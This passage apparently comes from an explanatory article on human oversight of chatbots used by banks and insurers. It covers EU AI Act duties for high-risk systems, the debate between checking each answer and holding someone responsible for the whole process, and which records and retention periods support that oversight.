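Much heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. A chatbot that assesses whether a customer qualifies for a mortgage is probably high-risk, but one that explains a repayment charge is not. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

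The Act will then require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. Firms that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

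Another EU law is more useful to customers of ordinary chatbots. Since June 2026, new rules on financial contracts sold at a distance have entitled customers who deal with an online tool such as a chatbot to ask for a person before they sign, unless more specific rules cover the product. This right does not guarantee accurate answers, so it helps only customers who suspect that something is wrong.

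### Must a person check each answer?

Regulators disagree about how much human oversight achieves. In Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026), executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warn that checking individual outputs is inadequate for managing generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have before using AI. An expert at the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, wants at least a human on the loop.

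One argument for responsibility over the whole process is that it addresses the causes of errors. If a manager removes an outdated price list, this protects every customer who asks afterwards, not just the one whose answer a reviewer would have blocked. Checking answers individually also can't detect most unfair treatment, since it appears only when someone compares many answers. Reviewers miss many errors, and their approval can make a poor system look safe. It also seems unjust to hold an employee who has seconds to approve each answer responsible for an error that began with a bad document or a badly set filter.

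Supporters of human oversight can reply that formal responsibility does not prevent false answers. A senior manager may learn about an error from a monthly report, long after customers have paid the wrong charge. Someone therefore needs to watch the system as it runs and have the power to switch it off. A low average error rate also does not help a customer who loses access to their money because of one wrong decision. When a decision is serious or hard to reverse, a person can consider circumstances that the system has no record of, and the customer can argue their case to that person.

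The two positions overlap more than their labels suggest. A manager responsible for the whole process could hardly do the job without people to monitor it, which is the minimum the European Banking Authority's expert wants. Both positions conflict with firms or rules that treat a reviewer's approval of each answer as sufficient on its own. The evidence on reviewers is a good reason to reject that view, but not to remove people from decisions where they have been shown to catch serious errors.

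A firm that relies on any of these arrangements needs evidence that it works. The table suggests what to keep.

| Arrangement | Records | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each answer | The draft, the sources the reviewer saw, the time taken, the decision and any changes | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch, by topic and customer group |
| A person monitors the system | Alerts, who was on duty, what they did and how quickly | Drills that measure how long staff take to notice a fault and stop the chatbot |
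| A manager is responsible for the whole process | Approvals and end dates for documents, reasons for thresholds, test results and corrections | Error rates from random samples, with margins of error, before and after each major change |

A log of approvals alone would prove little. If reviewers approved 99.9% of answers after five seconds each, they probably did not look anything up. A manager's signature on an annual report is also weak evidence unless the report includes measured error rates and the manager acted on them.

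Whichever arrangement it uses, the firm must be able to reconstruct a disputed answer. It must therefore keep the conversation, the passages the model received, the filter's score, and the versions of the model, instructions and price list in use at the time. In the Air Canada case, the customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A bank without its own record would have to rely on the customer's copy, and could not tell whether the error came from the document, the model or the review.

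How long to keep these records depends on the country and the service. US brokers generally have to keep customer communications for three years. In Britain, a customer can usually take a complaint to the ombudsman up to six years after the event, and sometimes later. A bank that deleted its chat records after six months might therefore be unable to defend a correct answer. Data protection law doesn't let firms keep personal information for longer than they can justify, so a bank should set a retention period in advance and record the reason for it.
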